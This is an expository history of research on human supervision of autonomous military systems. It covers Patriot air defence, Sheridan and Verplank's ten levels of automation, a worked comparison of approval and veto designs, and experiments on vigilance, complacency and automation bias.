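# Human oversight of autonomous military systems: a history of the research, from undersea vehicles to AI-supported targeting

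## What it means to supervise an autonomous system

Human oversight of autonomous military systems is the practice of directing and correcting machines that do most of their work alone, and the study of how people can do this. The machines include air-defence batteries, drones, undersea vehicles, automated cockpits and, more recently, software that proposes targets. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem for more than half a century, often with military funding.

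In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley describes how an operator supervises Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, in its automatic mode. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on Patriot goes back more than 35 years. When the radar detects an object and the software classifies it as a hostile missile, the operator may have information from outside the system that bears on whether the classification is right. The system does not need his permission to fire, and if he does nothing, it launches an interceptor. He can halt the engagement before launch or abort it while the interceptor is in flight.

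Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, with the same radar and operator, in which the system launches no missile until the operator authorises it. According to an Army field manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the system either carries out engagements by itself or waits for the operator's command, depending on the mode, and the operator can override any automatic decision to engage.

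### Supervisory control

In both modes the operator's job is supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), Thomas Sheridan, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) engineer behind the term, compares the supervisor to a boss and the machine to a subordinate. The supervisor gives the machine goals and constraints, typically as rules of the form "if the sensors register this pattern, take that action, otherwise take another", and the machine carries them out with its own sensors, memory and motors.

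Sheridan describes a system with two computers. One is with the supervisor and helps to plan the work, turn the plan into a program, monitor progress and diagnose failures. The other is at the work site and does the task quickly and reliably. A communication channel connects them over any distance. The supervisor therefore does not handle the task directly and sees it mostly through a display. The comparison with a boss is weakest here, because a human subordinate who meets a case the instructions do not cover can recognize this and call the boss, while a machine of this kind applies whichever rule fits the pattern.

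Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, take from Sheridan a list of five tasks that a supervisor performs, usually in this order:

1. Planning: deciding on a course of action before switching on the automation. In air defence this covers what to protect and against what.
2. Instructing: telling the computer how to do the job, for instance by setting the mode and the rules for classifying a radar track.
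3. Monitoring: watching that the work goes to plan.
4. Intervening: correcting or stopping the automation when it does not.
5. Learning: using the outcome to plan better next time.

Chen and colleagues add that the need for monitoring and intervening depends on how well people did the planning and instructing. This is easy to miss in the Patriot scene because the intervention draws the attention, but people had already chosen the automatic mode and written the rules the software would use to classify the object before it appeared on the radar.

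### If the operator does nothing

Military writers usually describe the operator's position relative to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot take a given action until that person approves or commands it. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. People are out of the loop when nobody can affect the action in time.

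Definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" vary. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an article for a NATO-affiliated air-power centre, defines a user as "in" the loop if they have complete control to start or stop the automation, and "on" the loop if they control only its planning. By that definition, the operator in Patriot's automatic mode is arguably "in" the loop rather than "on" it, because he can stop an engagement.

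Forms of supervision can be distinguished by what happens if the operator does nothing. Under an approval design, which the literature calls management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator to approve it. Under a veto design, or management by exception, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the operator objects in time. An abort stops an action already under way, which otherwise runs to its end. An operator who misses the chance to veto a missile launch may still be able to abort the attack, but only while the missile is in flight.

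Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. The process yields no decision without the contribution of a person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can prevent or change a decision that the process makes by default. The ten-level scale of automation that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, places approval at level five and veto at level six. Baum and Laux object that this numbering presents a change in kind as one more step up.

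The change from approval to veto makes it hard to tell whether the veto is working. The same missile leaves the launcher whether the operator has checked the track and agrees with the machine or has fallen asleep. Baum and Laux insist that the watchful operator's silence still has value, since he would have stopped a bad launch. Approval at least requires an act, though the act can be thoughtless, and Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become. A place in the loop or on it is a causal position, and they argue that a person also needs the information, ability and authority to use it.

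Supervision also depends on having time to intervene. One of their examples is a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks routes that the driver can override, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for the lane change and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking is over before the driver could react, so the driver is out of the loop for that function in practice, even if the dashboard has a button to override it.

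### How supervision goes wrong

To use a veto well, the operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. In most of the failures later in the field's history, operators either lacked this awareness or did not act on it.

Complacency means checking automation too little when it has usually been right. For example, an operator who has seen the system classify hundreds of tracks correctly stops looking closely at the next one. Automation bias means following a machine's advice instead of weighing the other available evidence. It also includes taking the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well. The two overlap and can be hard to tell apart in a particular accident.

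An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something that its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. A common cause is mode error, which means acting as if the machine were in one operating mode when it is in another. For example, an operator who wrongly believes that the system is in semi-automatic mode will wait for a request that never comes.

### The 1951 list

Accounts of this research usually start with a report on air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) wanted to know what people and machines should each do in a future control system. They saw possibilities ranging from full automation, through automatic control with a human monitor, to human control aided by better displays and computers. To choose among these, they compared the abilities of people with those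 of the machines of the day.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
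| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and colleagues said they could not foresee what machines engineers might build later, and they described some of their statements as little better than informed opinion. Several entries on the left of the list have since weakened, most obviously pattern recognition. But the list has a deeper problem that would remain even if every entry were still true.

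Suppose an engineer designs an air-defence system by using the table to assign each task to the better performer, person or machine. The machine searches the sky because that work is routine, calculates intercepts because that is deduction, and launches because that must happen within seconds. The person keeps judgement and improvisation, which are needed only in unusual cases. Most days bring none, but somebody has to notice when one arrives. Monitoring is not among the table's eleven entries, and it falls to the person because he has little else left to do, not because he is good at it. Each improvement in the machines takes another task from him and leaves him with more waiting.

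Fitts and colleagues knew that monitoring was a bad job to leave to people, who, they wrote, become inattentive and bored during long inactive periods and sometimes fall asleep. An alarm at the moment of failure may not be enough, because the monitor cannot decide intelligently unless he has understood the traffic picture for a short time beforehand. Decades later, "situation awareness" became the standard term for this understanding. The monitor must therefore stay fully informed at all times, in what they called "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for staying alert. They recommended that human tasks provide activity and be interesting in themselves, a principle that can easily conflict with giving each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine.

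Their other recommendation was to have machines monitor people instead of the reverse. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way, with people moving the traffic and mostly automatic devices guarding against collisions. This works well where engineers can write the safety rule in advance. It helps the Patriot operator much less, because it is uncertain whether a track is an enemy missile or a friendly jet.

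In 1951, Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that presented the report, warned in its foreword that readers might dispute the claim that people are poor monitors. Fitts and colleagues themselves listed it as a hypothesis to test in places such as power plants and military lookout posts. In 2017, Hawley reached much the same view as the report from experience with one weapon. He names sustained vigilance and situation awareness as the most problematic demands of supervisory control, and thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

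### Who paid for the research, and why

The field grew out of the Second World War. Sheridan recalls aircraft cockpits, gun sights and radios that did not fit the people who used them, and government laboratories that brought in university psychologists, physiologists and doctors to find out why. Some called the work "knobs and dials engineering". Many of the laboratories survived the war, and many of the scientists went home and founded their own, so the same people moved between military and academic posts. Fitts, for example, had been chief of the Psychology Branch at the Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory and was at Ohio State University by 1951. The Air Navigation Development Board, which had ties to the Air Force, the Navy and the civil aviation authority, funded the 1951 report. Its ten authors came from six university and two Air Force laboratories.

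Research on supervisory control followed the same pattern. McCandlish carried out the research for *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967) at MIT under an Air Force contract. The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, paid for the *Workshop on Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. Sheridan chaired the workshop, and one of its members came from NASA's Ames Research Center. The definition that Sheridan and Hennessy give comes from this workshop. The office's engineering psychology programme also supported Sheridan's *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984). NASA was interested because it needed machines that could work in space under a distant supervisor, and Sheridan credits the agency with the word "telerobot".

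Sending a machine in place of a person keeps that person out of danger, but it does not by itself reduce the number of people needed. A remotely steered vehicle still needs at least one operator. In 2010, Chen and colleagues expected future battles to involve hundreds of unmanned vehicles, and considered it desirable for one operator to supervise several of them on top of an already heavy load of other tasks. The number of vehicles one operator can supervise at once is called the fan-out. In a simulation by Cummings and Guerlain that Chen and colleagues review, operators redirecting missiles in flight could handle 16 before their performance declined. Other studies found lower limits for unmanned aircraft, and in general, the more manual work each vehicle needed, the fewer one person could manage.

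Speed was also a reason to move people from direct control to supervision. Hawley notes that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to take part directly in each step.

Both pressures favour the veto. If ten vehicles need approval at once, they wait in a queue behind one person. With a veto, they carry on while that person is busy elsewhere, so an armed force that wants more machines per operator has a standing reason to prefer it. But while the operator studies one vehicle's announcement, the time for objecting to the other nine is running out.

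## The 1978 undersea-vehicle report and the origin of the time-limited veto

A 188-page report on underwater vehicles placed approval at level five and veto at level six of its automation scale. Sheridan and Verplank wrote it at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory under a contract that ran from March 1977 to June 1978. They reviewed how people control unmanned submersibles from a distance, especially how they use a vehicle's arms and sensors to find, recover and work on objects. The Navy had a practical interest in this work. Its Naval Ocean Systems Center was developing a computer-controlled arm for a free-swimming submersible, and the Office of Naval Research paid for Sheridan's work on how a person might supervise such machines.

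### Remote control through a slow link

Around 1970, divers were still better than machines at most skilled underwater work. But they were close to the greatest depth the human body can stand, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A crewed submersible can go deeper but needs a pressure hull and life support. An unmanned vehicle needs neither, but its operator has to work through whatever connection reaches it.

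A cable gives a good connection but ties the vehicle to a ship. Without one, the vehicle must communicate mostly by sound, because seawater absorbs radio waves. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a vehicle three kilometres away receives a command two seconds after the operator sends it, and the operator learns the result at least two seconds after that. The operator also gets a poor picture, because sound carries little data. In experiments under Sheridan at MIT, well-trained operators could do familiar tasks with a badly degraded picture, and 50,000 bits per second was enough for the tasks tested. At that rate, a single image of 128 by 128 points in 16 shades of grey takes about 1.3 seconds to arrive.

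People struggle to steer continuously under these conditions, because the situation has already changed by the time they respond to it. As one remedy, Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* proposed laying a "predictor" over the slow video or sonar image, so that the operator could steer by the vehicle's predicted position rather than its position in the last picture. In simulation, this gave good control in conditions that otherwise made control "practically impossible".

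The other remedy was to give the vehicle a computer and have the operator command whole tasks. Sheridan's laboratory built such a system, SUPERMAN. To teach it to remove a nut, the operator placed the mechanical hand on the nut and pressed a button to record the position. He then entered a short program: grip with a set force, turn half a revolution, pull outwards. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, and the program sent the hand back for another turn. Otherwise, the nut was free. Sensing and correcting now took place at the bolt, without delay, so the operator could send few commands and send them slowly.

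The operator could interrupt the program at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button, but taking over was awkward and needed time, even in a laboratory. The mechanical arm had moved while the program ran and the operator's control arm had not, so the engineers had to build a separate transition state to realign the two before he could steer.

The MIT group distinguished two ways for a person and a computer to divide such work. They share control when both work on the same task at once, and trade control when one hands the task to the other. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) shows that engineers still debate the choice, for cars among other machines. Nobody in 1978 knew how to build a robot that could handle one-of-a-kind undersea jobs alone, so the group advised adding modest computer help while people kept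 the planning and the higher-level decisions. The group also expected better computers to take over some human functions and make the remaining ones more demanding.

### The ten levels

Once a computer can choose the next step as well as carry it out, the designer has to settle who gets the last word. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten possibilities for a single decision:

| Level | What the computer does |
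|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing until the person has made the decision and hands it over to be carried out |
| 2 | Helps by working out the options |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it |
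| 7 | Does the whole job and necessarily tells the person what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person |

Suppose a submersible finds an object on the seabed and its computer selects the action "grasp". At level 5, the vehicle sends this proposal to the operator and holds its position while it waits for approval. If the operator is busy or the link drops the message, the vehicle keeps waiting. This wastes time and perhaps battery power, but the vehicle doesn't act without approval.

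At level 6 the vehicle announces that it will grasp the object at a certain moment, then does so unless a stop command arrives. If the communication link is broken, the announcement may never reach the operator, or his veto may never reach the vehicle, and in either case the vehicle grasps the object. If the vehicle needed his approval first, a broken link would prevent the grasp.

The delay also reduces the time the operator has to respond. If the vehicle announces the grasp ten seconds ahead from three kilometres away, the announcement takes two seconds to arrive and the veto takes two to get back. The operator has six seconds to notice the message, look at a coarse picture, decide and press the button, and with only four seconds' notice he would have no time to do any of this.

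At level 7 the vehicle grasps first and reports afterwards. The report comes too late to prevent the action, but it can help the operator plan the next one, and it may arrive in time for him to abort a long action. A level 6 system that gives four seconds' notice over this link leaves him in the same position as level 7, because the hand closes before he can object.

### From "plenty of time" to "restricted time"

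In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Most later researchers quote the version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. In that version, the computer allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

The first wording makes sufficient time part of the definition. A system that gives the operator too little notice is not at level 6, and its designer has to show that a person can step in. The second wording allows any time limit, even two seconds, and if the operator cannot judge a case that quickly, the problem seems to lie with the operator. Sheridan may have meant only that the time to veto always runs out eventually, but the later wording lets a designer claim a human veto without having measured how long people need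 to use one.

Some versions of the scale omit the time limit. The petroleum engineers' encyclopaedia PetroWiki prints a revised eight-level scale on which, at level 6, the computer acts "unless human disapproves".

To turn "plenty" into a number, a designer would have to add the delay in the link to the time an operator takes to notice the announcement, understand the situation, decide, and respond. The time needed to understand the situation is the hardest to estimate because, as Fitts and colleagues had warned, it depends on what the operator already knew when the message came. The sum also covers only one announcement, and several may arrive together.

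### Rating four stages separately

By 2000 the scale had an obvious gap. It ranks ways of deciding and acting, but automation also shapes what a person knows before any decision comes up. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate a little or a lot:

1. Gathering information, for instance by pointing sensors and recording what they detect.
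2. Analysing it, for instance by classifying an object or predicting its path.
3. Deciding what to do.
4. Acting on the decision.

The division matters for a system like Patriot, whose automatic and semi-automatic modes differ only in the decision to engage. That decision is at level 6 in automatic mode and level 5 in semi-automatic mode. In both modes, the machine does nearly all of the work in the other three stages: tracking objects, classifying them, and launching and guiding the interceptor.

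So even when the operator's approval is required, he is judging a track that the software has already labelled as a hostile missile. If the label is wrong and he has no other information, he will probably approve the mistake. An army might improve human control more at the second stage, by showing him how the software classified the track or giving him an independent source to check the classification against. The 1978 scale would not reflect that improvement, because the decision would remain at level 5.

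The three researchers also proposed a way to choose the levels. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage and asks how it will affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, checking and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would cause.

### An illustration: what approval and veto cost

The harm from a wrong action has to be weighed against the harm from failing to act, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a machine proposes 1,000 actions, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The operator reviews 60% of all the proposals in time. Among those, he stops 80% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones.

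Under approval, an action goes ahead only if he attends to it and lets it pass. He attends to 30 wrong actions and misses a fifth of them, so 6 go through. He attends to 570 right actions and passes 95% of them, or about 541. About 409 right actions are lost, most of them because he never got to them.

Under veto, any action the operator does not look at goes ahead. He catches 24 of the 50 wrong actions, and the other 26 go through. The only right actions lost are the 29 or so he stops by mistake, which are 5% of the 570 he looks at.

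| | Wrong actions carried out | Right actions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 6 | about 409 |
| Veto | 26 | about 29 |

The veto saves 380 right actions but allows 20 more wrong ones, a ratio of 19 to 1. It therefore has the lower expected harm only if a wrong action is less than 19 times as harmful as a lost right one. If a wrong action is more harmful than that, approval is better.

The break-even ratio of 19 does not depend on how attentive or skilled the operator is, because he treats the actions he reaches the same way under both designs. The whole difference comes from the 400 he does not reach, of which 20 are wrong and 380 are right. If *w* is the share of proposals that are wrong, the break-even ratio is (1 − *w*)/*w*, which is 99 when 1% are wrong and 4 when 20% are wrong. If half are wrong, the veto is better only when a wrong action does less harm than the loss of a right one.

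For a weapon, the share of wrong proposals depends on the traffic as well as the software. During a heavy missile attack, most tracks that the software labels hostile may really be hostile. When no enemy is flying, every such label is false, even though the program is the same. A setting that made sense during the attack can therefore be badly wrong when there is no enemy.

The harms are hard to compare. A wrong action might be firing on a friendly aircraft, and a lost right action might be letting a missile reach a barracks, so a ratio of 19 between them is far from obvious. In undersea work, an action awaiting approval is usually just late, which does little harm and favours requiring approval. Much of the case for the veto therefore rests on opportunities that disappear unless taken at once.

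This comparison assumes that the operator is equally attentive under both designs, which is doubtful because only a machine that waits for an answer prompts him to give one. If approval raised his attention to 90% while it stayed at 60% under a veto, approval would let through 9 wrong actions and lose about 138 right ones. The veto would then be better only if a wrong action did less than about 6.4 times as much harm as losing a right one. Attention also tends to fall as people come to rely on automation, which would hurt both designs but let more wrong actions through under a veto. If the operator approves without thinking, the 80% in the example also falls.

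### The dispute over levels

The scale spread well beyond underwater vehicles, but in 2012 a Defense Science Board task force of outside advisers wanted the Pentagon to stop using levels. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), said the task force had reviewed many military-funded studies on "levels of autonomy" and found them "not particularly helpful" to design. The task force thought the services were underusing autonomy and was not asking for more caution about it.

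The Board's main complaint was that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also imply that a vehicle can have one level for a whole mission, when a drone might be at two levels at once, following its route unsupervised while its operator chooses every target. And when planners treat the levels as a roadmap and each higher number as progress, they buy separate automatic functions and get a system that works poorly when something unexpected happens. The Board connected such brittle designs with deaths from friendly fire, citing Hawley's work on Patriot.

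In place of levels it recommended looking at each design from three sides:

- **Who is involved.** A vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander need different help, and more automation for one creates more coordination for the others.
- **When in the mission.** The right division of work can change between launch, a routine transit and the arrival of an unexpected target.
- **What the design gives up.** A planner that finds the most efficient route, for example, may leave the operator stuck with a bad plan that is hard to revise.

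*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry by the lead of the Pentagon's autonomy research group, repeated the recommendation to adopt the framework.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues objected on more theoretical grounds. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), they argue that autonomy covers both what a machine can do without help and what it may do without permission, so it can't be placed on a single scale. A submersible that can grasp an object unaided but has to wait for a command is high in the first sense and low in the second. They recommend that designers start from how the person and machine depend on each other. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) likewise treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that both can be high. SUPERMAN is a fair example, since the arm removed the nut by itself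 and the operator could take control at any time.

Sheridan answers critics of the scale in his later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, which explains that the levels were meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that design guidance "was never intended in the original paper". The record supports him, since six years after the scale appeared, Sheridan and Hennessy were still reporting that researchers knew little about how best to divide functions between people and computers. The 1978 scale also covers a single decision, so a drone with two functions at different levels does not contradict it. The defence is weaker for the 2000 model, which was offered to designers as a guide.

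The defence of that model is empirical. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved people's performance in routine work but worsened it when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. If that finding holds, designers can use the model's stages to predict where automation failures are most likely to harm performance. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it holds outside the laboratory. They agree with the automation researcher David Kaber that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should move from artificial tasks to the problems of real workplaces.

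The critics are right to object to using one number for a whole weapon. "Level 6" does not specify how good the operator's information is, how many other tracks he is watching or how long he has to veto. But their alternatives still require a choice between level 5, where the machine waits for approval, and level 6, where it acts unless vetoed in time. The Board wanted designers to allocate each function explicitly between person and computer, and for each one somebody must still decide what the machine does if the person does not respond. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise talk of a human "in the loop" for reducing many differences to one, yet they too want designers to consider whether a machine acts unless halted or needs a positive instruction.

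## Why people stop checking reliable automation

A veto helps only if the operator notices that the machine is about to make a mistake. Research on how long people can stay attentive began in the Second World War, with the Royal Air Force's airborne radar observers. *Workload Transition*, a US National Research Council book, describes their long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, where they searched their screens for the "blips" of German submarines. They had extensive training and every reason to do well, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The RAF asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

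### Mackworth's clock

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the very simple task that Mackworth used in place of the radar. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one equal step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a 30-minute break.

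Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. A break after the first half-hour restored it fully. In another version, participants also waited for a telephone message, which made them perform worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Detection did not change when people were warned that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone, where they should expect more signals. Noyes, in a short history of vigilance research, lists what helped in Mackworth's experiments: shorter watches, breaks, feedback and, for a while, amphetamines.

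The participants could only report a signal, which may have contributed to the decline. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes a later experiment with a simulated drone in which participants who spotted a threat could destroy it with the mouse, and the decline disappeared. This fits the advice Fitts and colleagues gave in 1951 to build activity into a monitor's job, though on a quiet air-defence shift there may be nothing to act on for hours.

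### The 1993 complacency experiment

Mackworth's participants did all the watching themselves. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied what happens when a machine does the watching and a person only has to catch what it misses. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reported the first results to the Navy, which funded the work together with NASA. The published version is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993).

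Participants did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for faults. Automation helped them with the gauges.

A fault made a gauge's pointer drift away from the centre. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If not, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults.

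For one group, the automation's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of this group, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions, and the experimenters turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the fourth.

In the 1992 report on 24 people, the two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. The group with varying reliability then improved quickly, and after the fourth block it was catching more than 80% of the faults that the automation missed. The group with constant reliability continued to catch few of them. It did better once the automation had shut down completely, but still did not catch up with the other group. In the 1993 paper, which had 40 participants across two experiments, the difference began at about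 20 minutes.

The level of reliability had no detectable effect in this experiment, although people often cite it as proof that reliable machines make operators careless. People whose automation missed 7 of 16 faults were no better at catching the missed faults than people whose automation missed 2. Their performance depended on whether the automation's reliability changed. Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of reliability. Both levels of reliability were also far below what an operator would accept from real equipment. The researchers suspected that complacency would limit performance even with automation that was 99% reliable,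 but they did not test this.

In the second 1993 experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and the effect disappeared. They detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. When people also have to track a target and manage fuel, every glance at the gauges takes their eyes off a drifting target and an emptying tank, and the gauges are the easiest of the three to neglect because the automation is already monitoring them. The instructions also encouraged participants to favor the other two tasks, telling them to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also that the automation was imperfect and needed supervising.

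Complacency in this experiment came from having too much to do, unlike the decline in vigilance that Mackworth found, which came from having too little. An air-defence operator can face both conditions in one shift, when several tracks appear at once after hours of empty sky.

### Taking over from the machine

An operator who does notice a failure still has to deal with it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist writing about industrial process control, argued that automation makes this harder because designers automate whatever they can. As Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) summarises it, the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not eliminate. These tend to be the hard tasks, and losing the easy ones makes them harder still.

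One task left to the operator is taking over from the automation, which requires knowing how the process behaves and what state it is in. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, explains that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, which an operator of an automated plant rarely gets to do. Working out the current state takes time, and a failure may leave the operator very little.

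The other task left to the operator is monitoring. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's finding that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. She points out that requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

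She overstates Mackworth's result. A fall of about 10% is serious when one missed signal can mean a lost ship, but it doesn't show that people are unable to keep watch. Her argument about taking over doesn't depend on this result, since an operator who is wide awake can still be out of practice. In *The ironies of human factors* (2025), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that the field treats variation in human performance as a fault to remove or control, even though few of its usual solutions would work without people's ability to adapt.

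Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty of taking over from automation. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995 with a navigation task and a computer that gave advice. After the computer failed, people who had worked with more automation took longer to decide and had poorer situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that these people had been receiving answers passively instead of working them out themselves.

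Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided the work into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people controlled a simulated task that kept changing, with different functions automated, and the automation failed several times. Automating the last function helped most while everything worked, but the people relieved of it recovered worse when the automation failed.

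Automating the choice itself lowered workload and raised situation awareness but barely improved performance. This doesn't fit the assumption that problems start when the machine decides. Requiring approval also would not give the operator back the practice that seems to have mattered here, because the machine usually carries out the action whether the operator must approve it or can only veto it.

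Handing work back and forth between person and computer may help. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, people four times gave one of their three tasks to the computer for ten minutes and then took it back. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance after the return to manual control. Even in these short spells, people reported only 25% to 50% of the small deviations the experimenters had put into the automated task.

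### Missing what the machine misses, and following it when it is wrong

The machine in the complacency experiment gave no advice, but many systems do, and their users can make two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not report it. An error of commission is following the machine's instruction without checking it, or despite other evidence. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, measured both with Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and called the tendency behind them automation bias.

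In one experiment that Skitka reports in *Automation*, 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

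| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" follows from the other figures in its column.)

People working without the aid almost never missed the six events that it failed to report, while people working with it missed about 40% of them. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its six wrong instructions, even though instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Only one person followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

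The aided group still did better overall because the aid was usually right. It gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on events where the aid failed. If a mistake when the aid fails does more than about 1.8 times the harm of a mistake on an ordinary event, people were better off without the aid. The difference in harm could easily be larger than that when an aid helps decide whether an aircraft is hostile.

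The aid announced 94% of events. Its users estimated the figure at about 81% but followed the aid anyway, so too much trust doesn't explain the result well, at least if trust means a belief about reliability.

In air defence, an omission error would be failing to notice a missile that the software did not flag, and a commission error would be accepting the software's label of "hostile" for a friendly aircraft. Skitka's participants had to press a button to follow a wrong instruction, which resembles an approval design, and they rejected only about a third of the wrong instructions. Under a veto design, the wrong action would have gone ahead without a button press. The earlier comparison of approval and veto assumed that an operator stops 80% of the wrong actions he reviews. That assumption looks optimistic given Skitka's result, though trained crews with better information might do better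 than students.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events (errors of omission) and to follow wrong instructions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A likely reason is that trained people can check an instruction when they receive one, but nothing prompts them to check when they don't.

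### Whether "complacency" blames the wrong party

The word "complacency" suggests a moral failing. The psychologist Neville Moray objected to it around 2000 because nobody can look at everything at once. Even an operator who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some failures, so a missed failure is not enough to show complacency. A researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than was sensible.

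The gauges in the 1993 experiment illustrate his point. Each fault that the automation missed lasted ten seconds, so a person had to check the gauges at least every ten seconds to be sure of catching them all. That meant 60 checks per block to catch two faults when the automation was at its better setting. Someone who checked every 30 seconds, and spent the rest of the time on the tasks the experimenters had told them to focus on, would catch about a third of these faults.

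Still, the experiment suggests that the participants were partly at fault. A sensible person would check more often when the automation misses seven faults than when it misses two, but there was no sign that participants did. The group whose automation varied in reliability caught far more faults without doing worse at tracking or fuel management, so the other group apparently had attention to spare.

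Alberdi (2009), writing about computer aids in health care, objects to the related term "over-reliance" because such words misdescribe the causes and lead people who accept them to turn to training and new procedures, which address only some of those causes.

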